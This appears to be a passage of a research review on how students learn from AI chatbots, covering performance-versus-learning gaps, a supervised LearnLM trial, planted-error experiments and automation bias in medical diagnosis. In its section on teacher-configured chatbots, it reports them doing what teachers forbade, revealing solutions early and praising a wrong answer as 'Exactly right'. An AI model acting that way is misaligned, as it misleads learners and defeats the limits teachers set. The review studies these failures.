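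GPT-4 did not reduce learning in this study either. That may be because the students got it only after two hours of reading and writing by themselves, when they had already done most of the work that the knowledge tests covered.

### Why some studies find gains

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* that the many studies reporting that chatbots improve learning often measure performance instead. Performance is what students achieve during a task, perhaps with help, while learning is a lasting change they can show without help. The paper's main example is a meta-analysis of 69 studies that found an average benefit of 0.7 standard deviations. They think this benefit probably reflects immediate success on the task, but they do not say how many of the studies tested students without AI.

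Plain GPT-4 chat raised the Turkish students' practice scores by about 0.5 standard deviations but lowered their exam scores by about 0.2. A researcher who had collected only the practice scores would have reported a substantial benefit and missed the harm to exam performance.

Other gains were reported in studies with weak comparisons. Adkins gave 50 students on academic probation an exam, had them study with ChatGPT and then gave them an equivalent one. Their scores rose significantly. But no group studied without ChatGPT, so the students might have improved as much with a textbook, or simply because they had already sat a similar exam.

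The comparison group also helps explain the large gain from ChatGPT's worked solutions in Pardos and Bhandari's experiment, where the control group practised without any hints. The Turkish control group had books, notes and a teacher's review, and Liu and colleagues' control group saw the correct solution after each wrong answer, so a chatbot that is much better than no help may still be worse than ordinary study.

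The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), which reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The trial used LearnLM, a model that Google had adapted for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics platform. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages. In others LearnLM drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

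| Support after a wrong answer | Corrected the answer on the second try | Solved the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most because it shows how pupils answered a question on a new topic before receiving any help with it. LearnLM's 10-point advantage over written hints is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage over human tutors is less certain, with a 95% credible interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

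The 3,617 drafts contained only five factual errors. The tutors still changed about a quarter of the drafts, most often to adjust the pace when LearnLM's questions were likely to frustrate a pupil. The trial therefore shows that LearnLM and a trained tutor can teach well together, but not that a pupil alone at home would do as well with LearnLM.

These pupils had to attempt a question before they got help, and LearnLM was instructed to guide them to their own mistake. The Turkish students with plain chat and Liu and colleagues' participants could get the answer before trying anything. This is probably the most important difference between the studies that found gains and those that found harm. It also fits Fan and colleagues' result, since their students had already written a full essay. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged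 students, similarly concludes that AI can support self-regulation when it is designed to direct students to strategy and reflection and not to supply answers.

But the studies also differ in age group, subject, model and amount of human supervision. A direct test would give the same students the same accurate chatbot and vary only whether they had to attempt a problem before using it.

### When the tutor ignores its instructions

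The Turkish tutor version relied on GPT-4 to follow its written instructions. Teachers can now write such instructions for their own chatbots. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works in *EduWild*. They collected 900 conversations that users, mainly college students, had with 35 chatbots configured by their teachers, and had a language model check each conversation for 29 kinds of failure. On a sample of 45 conversations, the model's labels agreed well with those of two human coders (kappa = 0.85).

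The chatbots gave incorrect content in 10.1% of conversations. In 53.8% they skipped a step the teacher had required, such as first checking what the student knew, and in 16.6% they did something the teacher had explicitly forbidden.

Two of the 29 failures directly affect students who want to check their own work. A chatbot can affirm a wrong answer. In the researchers' example, a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and gets the reply "Exactly right, well done." It can also reject a right answer, such as a valid proof that differs from the model solution. Each failure affected at most 10% of conversations. The risk to a student who asks for a check could be higher, because many of the conversations, such as those about due dates and course rules, gave the chatbot no answer to judge.

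The average for giving answers away is misleading for the same reason. Chatbots revealed a full solution too early in 8.6% of all conversations, or about 77. Roughly four-fifths of these cases came from a single physics tutoring chatbot, which was meant to guide students through problems step by step but gave the solution away too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations. Its students were in much the same position as the Turkish students with plain chat, although their teacher had intended something closer to the tutor version.

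The researchers then added general instructions to ten of the chatbots, telling them among other things to check their facts, follow the teacher's steps and ask one question at a time. They tested the revised chatbots with 200 college students who played the intended users. Incorrect content fell from 10.3% of conversations to 2.1%, but early solutions rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With 100 conversations in each group, that rise could be due to chance. Liu, Xiao and colleagues suspect the trade-off is real, because instructions that stop a chatbot from asking too many questions may also make it give the answer sooner.

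## Students using a statistics chatbot with planted errors

An error in a chatbot's answer misleads only students who accept it. In the Munich study of statistics feedback, the researchers judged for themselves which errors students would notice. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether students notice errors. They built a chatbot for an introductory statistics course and programmed it to get certain facts wrong.

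The 177 participants were college students and adult learners, according to the study's press release, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025). They worked through practice problems on a site similar to Coursera and asked the chatbot whatever they liked. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small payment to encourage reports.

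On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems, while a group whose chatbot made no errors solved 60% to 66% of the same problems. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability, perhaps because some learners blamed themselves for the chatbot's mistakes.

The 15% figure probably understates how many errors learners noticed, because a person can notice an error without pressing a button. The scores give a rough upper limit on the share noticed. If learners solved about 63% of the problems in which they noticed an error, matching the error-free group, and none of the rest, their average score of 27.5% would mean they noticed about 44% of the errors. The true share would be lower if some people solved problems despite missing the error, and higher if people often noticed an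 error but still couldn't find the right answer, which is quite possible for beginners.

The study was a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap in scores. Learners also solved the practice problems with the chatbot at hand, so the scores do not measure how they would have done in a later exam. But the button and the payment, which a student at home does not have, alerted participants to possible errors and gave them a reason to look.

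### Why learners did not check

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This saves experts time, but beginners know too little to notice many conflicts. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported more errors, although catching an error may also have lowered their trust.

Non-native English speakers and learners with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell the most among women and among learners with little prior knowledge of statistics. A low reporting rate is a different problem from a large fall in scores. A non-native speaker, for example, may notice something odd but suspect that they have misunderstood the English.

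Tiffany Li suggests teachers might introduce such chatbots later in a course, once students know the basics. The suggestion makes sense given how participants decided what to check, but the study did not compare early and late use.

In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the chatbot instead. Learners using a version that gave shorter answers caught more logical errors, but they did not consult other resources more often. Shorter answers make faulty logic easier to see, but they don't make a false definition look less plausible.

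Another version always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the warnings need to be more credible and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

A warning on every answer doesn't help students tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. If it expresses doubt about all 100, each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it expresses doubt about eight of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones, an answer with a warning has a 47% chance of being wrong (8 out of 17), and one without has a 2.4% chance (2 out of 83). Students would then know which answers to check most carefully. They can't yet rely on chatbots to express doubt when they are likely to be wrong, as GPT-5's misplaced confidence on the Polish psychiatry exam showed.

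A general warning can change students' behaviour without making them check. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief had 252 seventh-grade pupils in Tokyo practise simultaneous equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. Maddox's hints were fixed in advance and contained no errors.

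The pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group (p = 0.02). The groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time taken. The researchers tested three outcomes, and the difference in hints would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for multiple tests. Asking for more hints is also an odd sign of caution, since pupils who doubted Maddox would have had less reason to seek its help. They may instead have become less sure of themselves.

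### Errors as an exercise

Nagashima and colleagues cite a 2013 algebra study by Booth and colleagues as evidence that students who work on incorrect solutions can gain a deeper understanding than those who study only correct ones.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing students' authentic mathematical problem-solving skills and confidence through error analysis*, studied error analysis using GPT-4's own mistakes. They compared two fifth-grade classes in Taiwan, with 59 pupils in all and the same teacher, as both worked on everyday word problems for about ten weeks. In a trial run, GPT-4 had solved only about 40% of ten such problems, and asking again had made little difference.

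In one class, pupils gave each problem to GPT-4. They ticked the steps in its solution that they thought were right, corrected the wrong ones and put a question mark next to anything they didn't understand. They then compared notes in groups of three or four and presented their conclusions to the class, and the teacher cleared up remaining mistakes. In the other class, pupils solved the problems themselves and the teacher explained the solutions.

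| Pupils | Error analysis, before → after | Ordinary teaching, before → after | p-value for the difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.61 → 5.71 | 3.23 → 4.58 | 0.069 |
| High achievers | 4.14 → 6.57 | 3.94 → 5.69 | 0.541 |
| Low achievers | 3.07 → 4.86 | 2.47 → 3.40 | 0.010 |

The paper's abstract reports a significant difference between the classes after the course, but the table shows one only among low achievers. The gap in their final scores overstates the method's benefit, because those in the error-analysis class started ahead. They finished 1.46 points above the low achievers in the other class but improved by only 0.86 points more (1.79 versus 0.93). Confidence in mathematics was clearly higher in the error-analysis class.

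With only one class in each group, the study cannot separate the benefit of analysing errors from that of discussing problems in small groups. The discussions probably mattered, as one pupil said they noticed the errors in GPT-4's solution only after a classmate pointed them out.

That pupil would have accepted the solution at home. The Taiwanese pupils knew that a solution might be wrong and had to find out where, and a teacher told them the answer before the lesson ended. Li and colleagues' participants came across errors while trying to solve statistics problems, and nobody corrected the ones they missed. Students can learn from an error once they know it is one, but if the chatbot presents it as fact and they believe it, they learn something false.

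In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for 12 mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, which was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth group received no feedback. Learners improved significantly whether the feedback was always right or always wrong, and both of these groups gained more than the group without feedback.

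Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners recognised the bad feedback and thought harder about the problems. The group whose feedback was always wrong spent more time and was more confused than the group without feedback, and learners rated feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. People have more chances to notice errors when every reply is wrong, so the lack of significant improvement in the group with half-wrong feedback fits this explanation, though it doesn't prove that this group learned less than the other two. None of the groups had a chatbot that was wrong only once in 20 answers, which would give students far fewer chances to become suspicious.

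### Wrong advice in medical training

Medical students need to spot wrong advice for their patients' sake as well as their own. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their basic courses but had not started their main hospital placements. They answered 25 questions in the style of the American licensing exam with no explanation, with a correct AI-generated one or with a misleading one that sounded plausible. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives these results:

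| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Both correct and incorrect explanations made students more confident. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could not use their confidence to decide which answers to check.

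Teng and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. But the results imply that students given a misleading explanation chose the option it favoured about 64% of the time (70% of the 91% they got wrong), compared with about 20% without an explanation. If correct explanations had been equally persuasive, students would have got about 64% of the questions right, not 23%. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to one option. If so, the trial shows that students follow a clear argument for a wrong answer, but not that they gain nothing from a chatbot that clearly gives the right one.

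The students also had little knowledge to check with. If the questions had five options, 21% is about what blind guessing would achieve.

Qualified doctors know much more, but wrong advice can mislead them too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

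Doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points on each. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, and the course clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors.

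Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes another study, in which doctors resisted wrong AI advice better. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Resistance increased with clinical experience. The two studies used different tasks, so it is hard to say how much experience protects against wrong advice.

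HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. A student can guard against this by writing down an answer before asking the chatbot. Doing so also preserves some of the practice that the Turkish students with plain chat lost by copying.

Trials with planted errors measure the harm from each wrong answer. A chatbot's overall effect also depends on how often it is wrong and how much its right answers help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either students without one or the model alone, so they must have corrected more of its mistakes than they added. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues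 (2026) found that students early in their training gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not seem to distinguish reliably between its helpful and harmful influence.

Programs that read medical images can both improve and worsen their users' diagnoses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the program was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong, for an overall gain of 4.4. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, a program led inexperienced doctors to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and to abandon a right diagnosis in 1.5% of cases. The balance of help and harm may be different for chatbots, because they give fluent arguments for their answers, while these programs only show a finding on an image.

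### What students say and what they do

Surveys provide little evidence of how often students check a chatbot's answers, because they mostly measure use and attitudes. In *Exploring Medical Students' Perceptions Regarding ChatGPT and AI*, Ignjatović, Anđelković Apostolović and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,212 students at the University of Niš in Serbia and found that 79.4% had heard of ChatGPT and 42.2% had used it. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites an Austrian survey in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies. The paper warns against treating such figures as direct evidence that students depend on AI or reason less well because of it. The figures don't rule out these effects either, since a student who uses a chatbot every day may check every answer or none.

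Asking students directly might not reveal much about how they will work with a chatbot. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) had 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 fill in questionnaires about AI and about how they monitor their own thinking, then solve six science problems with a chatbot. Their questionnaire answers did not reliably predict what they did on the problems.

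The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem and deliberately left important information out of half the prompts. Pupils with no special preparation accepted 67% of these inadequate prompts. After accepting one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question only 28% of the time, although the reply was likely to be incomplete.

Other pupils had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier on how language models work and fail. They accepted 52% of the inadequate prompts, asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, and gave modestly better final answers. The first two are large changes for two hours of teaching, but Clerc and colleagues assigned pupils by class rather than individually, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The study also did not measure whether pupils checked facts in another source.

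*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) looked at what students did with ChatGPT's advice on quiz questions and reached the more optimistic conclusion that they did not over-rely on AI. Students ignored correct advice and got the question wrong in 46 of about 315 attempts. They followed incorrect advice and got it wrong in only 13.

But these counts depend on how often ChatGPT was wrong. When wrong advice is rare, students can accept most of it and still seldom be misled. Students followed incorrect advice in 13 attempts, and in nine others they rejected it and found the right answer themselves. They therefore followed it in 59% of these 22 attempts. The true share may be lower, because the calculation leaves out anyone who rejected incorrect advice and still got the question wrong.

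*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations from a GPT-4 assistant that about 2,000 students could use in computer science courses. Only about 11% of the sampled conversations contained a follow-up question from the assistant, and students in advanced courses often ignored it. However, chat records don't show whether a student who stopped replying believed the answer or went to check it in a textbook.

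Checking an answer online can also reinforce a mistake. *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* found that students made more accurate diagnoses with Google, but their confidence rose even when they were wrong. If they already had a disease in mind, they focused on information that supported it. A student who searches for the diagnosis a chatbot has just suggested could easily do the same.

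### How many wrong answers get through

A simple calculation shows how a chatbot's accuracy and a student's checking combine. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's answer is right, and *d* the probability that the student catches a wrong one. The share of all answers that are wrong and that the student accepts is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the student catches one error in five, the student will accept a wrong answer on 8% of problems (0.10 × 0.80). That is between one and two wrong answers, on average, in a homework set of 20 problems. If the chatbot's accuracy rises to 97% and the student still catches one error in five, the share falls to 2.4%, or about one wrong answer in every two homework sets.

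As chatbots get better, however, students may trust them more and check them less:

| Chatbot's accuracy (*a*) | Errors the student catches (*d*) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% |
| 97% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 97% | 0% | 3% |

A student who used to catch one error in five is much better off with the improved chatbot even if they stop checking, because they can't accept more wrong answers than the chatbot gives. A careful student who used to catch four errors in five will accept more wrong answers from the better chatbot than they did from the worse one if their detection rate falls to 20% or lower. Less checking can also cancel out a small improvement in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92% and a student who caught one error in five stops checking, the wrong answers they accept still make up 8% of all answers.

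A radiology study suggests how low *d* can be after a run of correct answers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI program. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from this study how much of the fall came from the trust they had built up.

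The value of *a* also changes with the question. Researchers at the University of Wollongong tested a chatbot that gave law students feedback. Between 40% and 54% of conversations about problem scenarios contained inaccurate or misleading feedback, compared with 6% to 27% of those about simpler short-answer questions. A student who has learned to trust a chatbot on easy questions may therefore trust it too much on hard ones.

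Even a measured error rate depends on someone's ability to detect errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the British trial of LearnLM, reported very few factual errors, but it counted only those that the supervising tutors flagged. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. If a tutor had overlooked an error, the message would have counted as correct.

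The detection rate can also fall while a student checks as carefully as ever. Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors in 100 answers. Five contain a contradiction, and the student catches two of these. The other five are plausible false statements, and the student catches none. The detection rate is 20%, and the student accepts eight errors. If a newer model makes only three errors, all plausible, the student will accept all three, and the detection rate will fall to 0%. The student will learn fewer false things than before, but rereading the answers will no longer catch any errors.
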